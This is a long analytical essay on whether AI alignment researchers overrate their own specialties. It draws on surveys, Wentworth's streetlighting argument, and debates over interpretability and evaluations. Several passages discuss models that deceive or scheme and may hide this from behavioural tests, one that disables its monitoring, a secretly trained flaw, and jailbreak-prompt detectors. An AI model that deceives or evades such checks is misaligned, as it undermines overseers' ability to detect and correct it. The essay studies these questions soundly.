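*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom had responded to a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising research directions and theoretical approaches as the least promising. They also accurately predicted how the community as a whole would answer.

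These respondents also rated areas other than their own, so the low standing of theory in O'Brien's ranking is probably not due only to theorists rating their own work strictly. However, the main results are averages for the whole sample, so they depend on how many respondents work in each area. Suppose outsiders rate interpretability and theory 3.7 each, and insiders in both areas rate their own 0.8 higher. If half the sample works on interpretability and 5% works on theory, interpretability averages 4.10 and theory 3.74. Interpretability then looks more promising only because more respondents work on it.

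Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. They work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, and say these approaches would probably count as theory in their survey. The ratings do not test their explanation, and researchers could also prefer evaluations because measurable progress is a good reason to expect further work to succeed.

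A 2026 poll comes closest to measuring a gap between specialists and the wider community. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put a series of statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then to a wider community. One statement said that, at the margin, work on s-risks in AI (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on x-risks (existential risks, such as human extinction). CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports average responses of +1.2 for the panel and −1.2 for the community, on a scale from −5 to +5. CaML describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks and suggests that the panel's research interests may partly explain the difference.

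The question is suitable because it asks people to compare two areas, and both groups answered it. But CaML chose the panel, and nobody knows how many members count as insiders. One reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five who worked mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and two more who focused on suffering. If only half the panel were insiders, the 2.4-point difference could understate the gap between insiders and outsiders. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since the panel's answers varied so much that another 14 similar people might easily have averaged a point higher or lower.

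Both groups disagreed that s-risk research was on track, so the panel did not view everything about the subject favourably. This is weak evidence about motives, because poor progress on an important problem makes the case for funding it even stronger. Selection alone could also explain the difference.

Interviews are less precise than surveys but show the reasons people give. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covers 17 interviews with AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which activity would most reduce existential risk, six people favoured interpretability, four favoured tests of models' outward behaviour, and four favoured governance research. Two opposed prioritising interpretability.

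Some answers were close to the respondent's own work. Gillian Hadfield favoured research on AI systems that can infer a society's rules by observing it, and she was running experiments on whether training could give agents this ability. Selection, expertise, habits of framing and a directional motive would each produce such a match.

Nine of the 17 interviewees thought AI safety had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, and four made a similar complaint about the field's research. The interviewer approached members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the criticized theoretical work, but none was available. The interviews therefore include many opinions of theory from outsiders and few from theorists, while O'Brien's ratings have the opposite weakness.

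Holly Elmore, one of the 17 respondents, explicitly blamed motivated reasoning for the preference for technical solutions over policy. She said people in AI safety had convinced themselves that the best way to save the world was to do work they also found fun and interesting. She herself argued for public campaigning and regulation. Two other respondents agreed that the movement had underestimated policy or public opinion. People could make that mistake without motivated reasoning. Another respondent, Jamie Bernardi, attributed it to distrust of governments.

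### Whether knowing more makes people more worried

If specialists value their area because they know more about it, people's opinions should change as they learn about it. Field (2025) examined this for AI safety as a whole in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed, and asked how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements. The table gives average agreement with three of the statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

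| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were far more worried than the others, but no more inclined to reject the claim that safety work wastes time. People in industry rejected it slightly more firmly. These results are suggestive at most, because the safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which implies that only seven of them answered, and most came from a single fellowship.

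Across all the experts, those who knew more safety ideas tended to be more worried. One idea was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

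Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who think the danger is imaginary may never look up the terms. The safety researchers also contribute to the correlation between familiarity and concern, since they know the ideas and take the risks seriously. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond to the survey.

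He also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings might have had more effect. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and a few minutes of reading does not give someone knowledge of a field.

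Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning methods, so each group could blame the other's opinions on ignorance.

### A survey that could measure the gap

A survey could measure the own-specialty gap by asking researchers in every specialty to name their main area and rate the importance of every area. It would ask the same people before they entered a specialty and again some years later. The comparison group should be alignment researchers from other specialties, because low ratings from the wider AI profession might show only that people don't know the work. In Field's survey, 63% of the AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

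The invented ratings below show how selection would appear in the results.

| Average rating of interpretability | Before entering a specialty | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| People who go into interpretability | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| People who go into other areas | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A survey taken only at the end would show a gap of 0.8. Since 0.6 of that existed before anyone entered the specialty, selection accounts for three-quarters of the gap. The remaining 0.2 could come from what people learned, habits of framing, or motivated reasoning. It could also come from hasty first answers, as in Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice experiments, so newcomers should rate the areas twice before choosing.

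Comparing people who enter different specialties over the same period also matters, because an area's real importance can change. Evan Hubinger said in *Big Picture AI Safety* that experiments had become much more valuable over the previous three or four years because there were now capable models to study. Such a change would raise ratings of experimental work among researchers generally, so a rise only among the people who do it would need another explanation.

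Even before-and-after ratings can't isolate the effect of working in interpretability, because people who go into it may have been warming to it already. Random assignment could solve this problem. Suppose a training programme has forty newcomers whom both an interpretability mentor and an evaluations mentor would accept, and who have no strong preference between the two. A lottery sends half to each mentor. The two groups should start with the same average opinion of interpretability, so if one later rates it 4.2 and the other 4.0, either the training or chance produced the difference. Limiting the lottery to these newcomers would keep the programme from placing people where they fit poorly.

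Training in a specialty gives researchers both information about it and a stake in it. Li used citations to separate the two, but researchers have no comparable measure of a specialty's importance. A survey could instead vary the stake by telling a random half of respondents that their ratings would go to a funder and the other half that only researchers would see them. If specialists rated their own area higher when money depended on it, information could not explain the difference. They might be exaggerating on purpose rather than believing their ratings, though, and a survey can't vary the stake of a whole career.

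The main practical obstacle is sample size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a study needs about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 points, and the field could easily supply that many. Detecting a gap of 0.2 points takes about 565 people in each group, which is more than O'Brien and colleagues invited altogether. Adjusting for each person's earlier ratings might reduce this to about 290 in each group, still more than five times the number who answered their survey.

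## Arguments by theorists, interpretability researchers and evaluators for their own work

A survey rating shows how important someone thinks an area is, but not whether their reasons are good. Published arguments give the reasons, so readers can check each step, as well as what the author stands to gain from persuading them.

### Alignment theory and the streetlight

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, opens his December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment* with the old joke behind the term "streetlighting", in which a drunk man looks for his keys under a streetlight, though he lost them in the park, because "this is where the light is". Wentworth claims that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems rather than those that might decide whether humanity survives. He takes that claim as given, links to earlier posts that defend it, and tries to explain how the field got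 into this state.

His main explanation is a form of selection. Alice, a newcomer, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on are misleading. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

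This can produce a large imbalance when it happens across a field. Suppose 50 newcomers start on each problem, and each year 80% of those on the hard one and 20% of those on the easy one leave. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one, although nobody has changed their mind about which matters more. Wentworth notes that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. His model can therefore explain the imbalance, but it gives no reason to think the field has chosen wrongly.

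In his account, companies select ideas too. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes that racing rules out safety, and the other's view leaves some room for racing. The company adopts the second view. The second thinker may be sincere, because it is the executive who wants a convenient answer.

Wentworth's second explanation concerns an individual's thinking, and is closer to motivated reasoning. Carol is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors so thoroughly that nobody would see anything wrong, and briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards. She may say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying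 assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that her work will help align nearer-term systems that can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

He adds that someone who flinches will always find a rationalization, and another if argued out of the first. This makes the model hard to test, since a researcher who had carefully compared both problems and chosen the easier one might also say that partial progress is useful. One commenter doubted that the flinch happens much, because people in the field gain respect by pointing out new difficulties.

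Wentworth would get past the flinch by recruiting people who can see a way into the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. He blames the field for instead bringing in fairly typical science undergraduates by relying on university clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He would also like the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

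These changes would bring more people and support to the kind of research Wentworth does. They would not reward his credentials, since he has only an undergraduate degree and says skill matters more than the certificate. He also gave interpretability some credit, saying in the comments that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected.

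### When searching under the light is correct

LessWrong users review notable posts about a year after they appear, and the reviewers of Wentworth's post disagreed sharply. The harshest, who gave it −4 points, was probably the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa, since *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* mentions "Thomas's review of John's postmortem" as interesting. He wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritizing by tractability. He also thought that about 80% of the post amounted to a person who likes physics-style approaches complaining that most alignment researchers have different taste.

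Simple arithmetic supports the point about tractability. Suppose the drunk's keys have a 20% chance of being under the light and an 80% chance of being in the park. An hour's search would find them half the time if they were under the light, but only 2% of the time if they were in the dark park. The first hour therefore has a 10% chance of success under the light and 1.6% in the park, so he is right to start under the light, even though the keys are probably in the park. Each failed hour makes it less likely that the keys are under the light. After three failed hours, another hour has a 1.5% chance of success there and 1.9% in the park, so he should move to the park.

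If there is only a 1% chance that a man's lost keys are under the streetlight, he should start by searching the dark park. Wentworth thinks alignment is roughly in this position, and the reviewer does not. They disagree about whether work on easy problems has any real chance of leading to the solution, and neither man can settle that by taste. By the same arithmetic, working on easy problems would be a mistake even on the reviewer's view if the field continued long after it should have given up.

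Kwa also says in the review that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. A commenter speaking for the programme said that only about 20% of participants in its last four rounds had been undergraduates, and that student groups were among its smaller sources of applicants. This weakens Wentworth's account of recruitment but not the selection model, because experienced professionals also tend to drop projects that make no progress.

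Leo Gao, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth conceded the point about the quantity of bad work, but said his complaint was that the bad work in alignment attracts the most imitators. Gao answered that AI research had once had the same problem. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly noticed the first papers on how performance improves with scale, though both turned out to be important.

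A second reviewer disliked the practice of diagnosing opponents' "cognitive deficits" and found the proposal to recruit cleverer people uninteresting. A third gave the post +4 and called the flinching model insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity, without directly trying to solve the problem. On that view, someone who leaves a hard problem for a more interesting one may be doing what the field needs.

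### Two cases for interpretability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He writes that developers train AI systems without designing their internal workings, so they cannot say why a model does what it does. A model might learn to deceive people or seek power, and tests of its behaviour might miss this because a deceptive model would hide it. Researchers who could read the model's internal computations could check for these tendencies without relying on how it behaves. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal them before release.

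As progress towards this, he reports that researchers have found millions of internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and have begun to trace how a model combines them into an answer. In one Anthropic experiment, a team secretly trained a flaw into a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But teams also made progress by searching the training data and testing the model's behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence that interpretability can help than that it is necessary.

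Amodei argues that reliable interpretability would be very valuable, and that extra effort now would make it reliable in time. His reasoning about hidden deception supports the first claim, whoever makes it, but the second needs different support. He thought reliable interpretability might take five to ten years, and that extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He concludes from this that interpretability must speed up. A reader could equally conclude that funders should favour methods that will be ready sooner. Choosing between these conclusions requires comparing interpretability with those methods, which Amodei does not do in any detail.

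Anthropic has one of the best-known interpretability teams, and Amodei says openly that the company will try to turn this work into a commercial advantage, especially with customers who need explanations for decisions. He also urges competitors to invest more in interpretability, which would reduce any advantage Anthropic gained.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also defends interpretability but makes weaker claims about its value for alignment. Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised about the next five years of interpretability. He calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas and hopes to recruit more colleagues to it.

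Some sceptics think neural networks are too complex to understand, but he replies that people built these systems and can inspect every part, while biologists study living things with neither advantage. Others think engineers can do without theory, which he compares to structural engineers doing without models of wind. He answers the claim that interpretability has improved nothing with two examples. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of looking inside an image classifier to build a better one, and later discoveries about how language models copy earlier patterns in a text led to improved designs.

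Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, even when it uses none of the field's specialised methods. This lets him credit interpretability with many major advances in AI. But AI developers would do informal analysis anyway, so its successes are little help to a funder deciding whether to pay for the specialised methods.

Potts uses a narrower definition of interpretability when he turns to safety, a shift readers can notice without knowing the reason for it. In 2025, OpenAI found that a version of its GPT-4o model had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced it by what Potts calls "free-form analysis", and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. The tracing would count as interpretability under his earlier definition, but he treats the episode as one where interpretability played no known part,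 and says he still has no safety success story to point to.

Potts argues that interpretability is critical for AI as a whole, and he advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". But if his livelihood depended on judging how dangerous a model was, he says he would mainly rely on evaluations in the near term, with large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term, when behavioural tests start to fail.

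His closing encouragement is weaker. He lists fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks until recently. A list of successes doesn't show how often dismissed fields succeed, because people forget most of the ones that fail. A theorist could use the same list to defend alignment theory.

### Whether interpretability is popular for the wrong reasons

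Some critics have questioned the motives for funding interpretability, as well as whether it works. They suspect that AI companies support it because understanding a model also helps to improve it. They compare it to the American space programme of the 1960s, which received large budgets partly because its rockets shared some technology with ballistic missiles.

In 2024, several alignment researchers disputed the claim that interpretability is popular because it is commercially useful. One argued that it had not yet led to any major improvement in AI systems that would not have happened without it. He thought people chose it because they could define a project, get results and learn quickly whether they were right. He said most research that might align very capable systems offers none of this and is soul-grinding to work on. He often argues that the field is "streetlighting", or working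 on problems that are tractable rather than important, but he saw no need to explain this by commercial incentives. Others pointed to careers, since newcomers who learn interpretability also learn skills that well-paid machine-learning jobs require.

These explanations imply different things about researchers' beliefs. If companies choose the work for its profits, individual researchers may have unbiased opinions but get hired more often when those opinions suit the company. If newcomers choose it for the career, they have a directional motive to think it important, because few people want to believe they picked a safe career over a useful one. If they choose it because they make progress on it, Wentworth's selection model is enough to explain their beliefs.

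Critics make a related complaint about other work at AI companies. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists strategies that it describes as likely to repeat the field's past mistakes. One is "alignment research" that closely resembles work on making models more capable, especially building automated alignment researchers.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided", and Transformer reports that he attributes the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Hendrycks also has a stake, because he helped develop a rival approach that studies patterns across a whole network. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the field's attractions more cheerfully in a 2024 paper, citing free pizza, students' need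 for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

Even if the critics are entirely right about the funding, whether interpretability will reduce the danger from AI depends on what its methods can detect. Similarly, Congress's reasons for paying for the Moon rockets didn't determine whether the rockets could get there. Several researchers who have tested interpretability methods have since scaled back their own claims.

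### The case for evaluations

In January 2024, Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made an unusual case for its specialty by pointing out the field's weaknesses. *We Need a Science of Evals* argued that governments and companies were starting to base important decisions on evaluations that were not yet reliable enough to support them. It cited a study in which small changes to a prompt's format, such as spacing and punctuation, altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo wanted evaluators to establish how precise their tests are and how much of a model's possible behaviour they cover, as engineers do in fields such as aviation.

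The finding about formats makes the argument for caution convincing, and the argument would be just as convincing if a critic of evaluations made it. Apollo also concludes that people should invest in better evaluations, a conclusion that benefits Apollo. That conclusion follows only if better tests are achievable and would change what developers do.

A calculation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 10, and releasing a dangerous one does harm of 200. A developer that releases everything causes an average net harm of 11 per model. If a test catches 80% of the dangerous models with no false alarms, and the developer withholds every model that fails, the average becomes a net benefit of 5. If the developer ignores the results, the average is still a net harm of 11.

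*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post written when the evaluator METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar limit to evaluations. Its author was very excited about the centre's evaluations but classed them as governance, because they buy time and don't try to solve the technical problem directly. Evaluators can accept this and still call their work crucial, provided that someone uses the time to solve the problem. The author also doubted the centre's mathematical work, because almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and intuition.

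In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies should test for dangerous abilities earlier and tell outsiders more about the models they were developing. Companies had mostly promised to test their models shortly before release. But before then, a thief could steal a model, staff could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims of its own while the company was using it internally. Earlier testing would create more work for evaluators, but arguing for it also meant admitting that testing shortly before release, the best-known use of evaluations, came too late to prevent some of the harm. Readers can check the argument without trusting METR because it rests on the order of events.

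The most pointed criticism of evaluations came from other evaluators. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. In one famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have been coining a name for the swan or labeling the water and the bird separately. Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research also relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, and attributed intentions to models without establishing that the models had them.

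A control condition matters because a model may behave badly for several reasons. If a model disables its monitoring after an instruction to achieve its goal at any cost, it may be scheming or following the instruction. Running the same test without the instruction can help evaluators distinguish between the two.

As Transformer reports, the same paper warned that researchers who are worried about AI may be prone to "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". It also noted that a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of the papers it criticised. These remarks may explain the errors, but the evidence that there were errors is the missing controls. If an evaluator reran a test with proper controls and got the same result, the original researcher's worries about AI would no longer be a reason to doubt the result. The criticism covers studies published by mid-2025, so it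 can't settle how later models behave.

### Disciplines that want to be part of alignment

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote the best-known appeal for help from another discipline, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, in 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. They argued that teaching AI systems what people value requires asking people questions, and that the answers will reflect ignorance and bias as well as values. Debate between AI systems might help a human judge give better answers, but only if people are good enough at telling honest arguments from misleading ones. Language models couldn't yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in the AI systems' roles, which social scientists know how to run.

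Irving is a computer scientist and Askell a philosopher, so neither was recommending their own discipline. But Irving had helped invent debate as an alignment method the year before. He had a stake in the method's success, but the experiments the paper proposed could show that it didn't work.

Later experiments tested parts of the argument. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Models had thus become good enough to replace the human debaters, which removed one of the original reasons for needing social scientists, but the other reason still applies as long as people are the judges.

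Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, which supports including people who study those judgements. It doesn't show that their contribution matters most, because mathematics and computer hardware are also used at every stage, and nobody concludes that alignment is largely a hardware problem. To compare disciplines, a funder would need to know which of these inputs currently limits progress.

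Boeglin's law-first approach relies instead on the similarity between AI systems and human agents, which makes legal ideas a sensible place to look. Whether they should come first depends on how much of their success came from the ideas themselves rather than enforcement. A human agent who betrays a client may face damages or prison, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

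Both arguments begin with the claim that the authors' subject is relevant and end with something close to the claim that it is central. The claim of relevance is well supported in both cases, and it is also the one the authors' training best equips them to judge.

### Why accusations of bias cancel out

A critic can describe the habits of any specialty as bias, and its members can describe the same habits as good sense.

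| Specialty | The accusation | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | It avoids experiments that might prove it useless | The important questions concern systems that don't exist yet |
| Interpretability | It picks problems that yield results quickly | Researchers need feedback to learn anything |
| Evaluations | It finds dangers because its funding depends on them | Someone has to look for dangers before they do harm |
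| Other disciplines | They see their own subject everywhere | Alignment does involve people and institutions |

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an example of what the field needs, showed in the comments on Wentworth's post that the same kind of argument could be made about Wentworth. He did this by parodying Wentworth's story about the chief executive. In the parody, a physicist turned alignment researcher wants to write a post-mortem of the field, perhaps to excuse the lack of evidence behind his own programme. He can either engage carefully with other people's research or dismiss it provocatively, and he dismisses it because that takes less work. The parody explains Wentworth's post exactly as well as Wentworth's story explains his opponents' research, and neither comes with evidence about what anyone was thinking.

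It is a genetic fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because of how someone came to believe it. Even if Wentworth preferred theory only because he enjoys physics, his selection model would still predict that people leave problems on which they make no progress, and anyone could test this by following newcomers for a few years. Similarly, proof that his critics wanted to protect their jobs would not weaken their point about tractability.

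As with the ratings in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, bias affects the order of priorities only if one group exaggerates more than another. The usual accusations of bias give no reason to think that one group does, since every group can make them.

Some advocates treat an area's problems as reasons to put more work into it. Potts calls three of the sceptical positions a "call to action" for more or better interpretability research. Apollo treats the unreliability of evaluations as a reason to invest in them, and Wentworth treats the lack of progress on hard problems as a reason to recruit people who can work on them. Each may be right, since an unsolved problem may well need more work. But if success would also be a reason to give the area more money, its record has no influence on the conclusion. This weakness tends to go with bias, and a reader can detect it without discussing motives.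 An advocate can fix it by stating in advance which results would justify spending less.

### When an author's stake is fair evidence

Dismissing an argument because of who makes it is a genetic fallacy when the reader can check the argument. Often the reader can't, and has to decide how far to trust an expert's judgment. The expert's stake then matters, because it affects how likely they would be to give the same answer if it were wrong.

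In an invented example, a funder gives a 30% chance that interpretability is the field's best hope. An interpretability researcher would say that it is 90% of the time if this is true and 75% of the time if it is false, so hearing them say so multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the funder's estimate to 34%. An informed theorist might say it 50% of the time if it is true and only 10% of the time if it is false, so hearing it from the theorist multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the estimate from 30% to 68%. The funder can give the researcher's opinion less weight without accusing them of motivated reasoning, since a sincere specialist who entered the field because they believed in it would be just as predictable as a motivated one.

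By the same reasoning, a statement is stronger evidence when it doesn't help the speaker's case. Advocates of interpretability would be glad to announce a clear safety success, so Potts's statement that he had none in August 2025 is good evidence that there was none, or at least no public one. But the statement also partly serves his interests, because it supports his advice that the field should look for uses beyond safety.

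An author's stakes also affect which evidence readers see. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Suppose a company's researchers complete five studies with reassuring results and five with worrying ones, and the company publishes all of the reassuring studies but only two of the worrying ones. Readers will see mostly reassuring results, even though each study is sound and no researcher has reasoned badly. Readers who know about this selection can correct for it only by guessing how much is missing.

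Non-profits avoid that pressure but depend on a small number of donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer. The same few donors fund much of the training for new researchers. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and related organisations. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

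All the specialties benefit if donors continue to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, but they compete for those donors' money. Theorists and evaluators have good reason to expose each other's exaggerations about which area matters most, but much less reason to question the danger itself, so their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different sources of income.

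Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. This is no reason to doubt the article's figures, since others can check them. The disclosure is more useful for judging what the article might have left out. It is mildly reassuring on that point, because much of the article's criticism is of organisations that Coefficient Giving also funds.

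## Researchers who turned against their own approach

Some alignment researchers have concluded that their own approach fell short, including one of the best-known interpretability teams and an institute that did much of the early work on alignment theory. This would almost never happen if motivated reasoning were strong in every specialist.

Little models motives as multipliers on the odds, which roughly indicates how strong a motive such reversals rule out. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident in a method, or odds of 4 to 1, and each failed test halves the odds. Without a motive, the odds drop below even at the third failure. A motive that multiplies the odds by e delays this to the fourth failure, and one that multiplies them by 100 delays it to the ninth. Someone who gives up after four failures probably had no overwhelming motive to carry on, but may well have had a moderate one.

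### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for one concept, because the model represents more concepts than the list has entries. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to convert each list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuild the original from it. Researchers hoped that each entry in the longer list, called a latent, would match a concept people recognise, such as a question mark or an intention to deceive.

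In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, were to build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for larger models and to learn more about how SAEs work (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). Eleven months later, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in March 2025. They and much of the field had put a lot of effort into SAEs, but it was unclear how well SAEs worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against. So the team looked for a practical task on which SAEs ought to do well, and chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

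The researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe computes a weighted sum of activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for the final test. The test included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training, as well as harmless requests built around harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

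The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of its training data. But the linear probe did better. Even on unfamiliar prompts, it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training data. One using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

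SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. The team looked at which latents best separated the two sets of prompts and noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe and so made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results from simpler methods, both at finding such flaws and at other tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Their paper is not fully independent support for the DeepMind team's conclusion, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda were among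 its authors.

Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening but would not have changed course because of it alone. Other groups had also reported failures with SAEs, for example in making models forget dangerous information, and the few clear successes seemed contrived. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple alternatives. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They planned to study models trained to deceive, models that reason in writing before they answer, and what changes inside a model between versions.

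Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had also built methods on SAEs, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that work better on unfamiliar prompts. The team had admitted in its report that it was now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform other methods on such a test. Marks also thought that some of the wider evidence counted against interpretability as a whole and not only against SAEs, because if a simple method that explains nothing does the job, the job needs less interpretability than people thought.

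Whether the failure discredits one method or the whole specialty depends partly on whether linear probes count as interpretability. Probes read a model's internal activations, so an interpretability team can regard them as its own tool. Marks says a probe used only to sort prompts is ordinary machine learning, because nobody learns anything about the model from it. Potts's broad definition of interpretability raised the same problem, because a specialty can survive almost any failure if its members can relabel whatever works as part of it.

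### From one method to the whole programme

Nanda went further in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which rejected the argument by Amodei and others that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. He wrote that he used to believe this, and even that it was the only such path. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model could fool behavioural tests. Nanda thought this applied a stricter standard to those tests than to interpretability, because superposition and errors in existing tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't deceptive.

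He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one of several imperfect safeguards. But for the first very powerful systems it was "probably not my first choice", and he thought monitoring a model's written reasoning offered easier gains. As a leading interpretability researcher, he had an obvious stake in the opposite conclusion, so his statement is unusually good evidence that he believed it. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because he was forecasting future research, and he called such forecasting "a highly questionable endeavour".

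Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours that July and summarised his view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious version of the field. Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" in the interview and described them as simple, boring and effective.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's whole interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for its real aim, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

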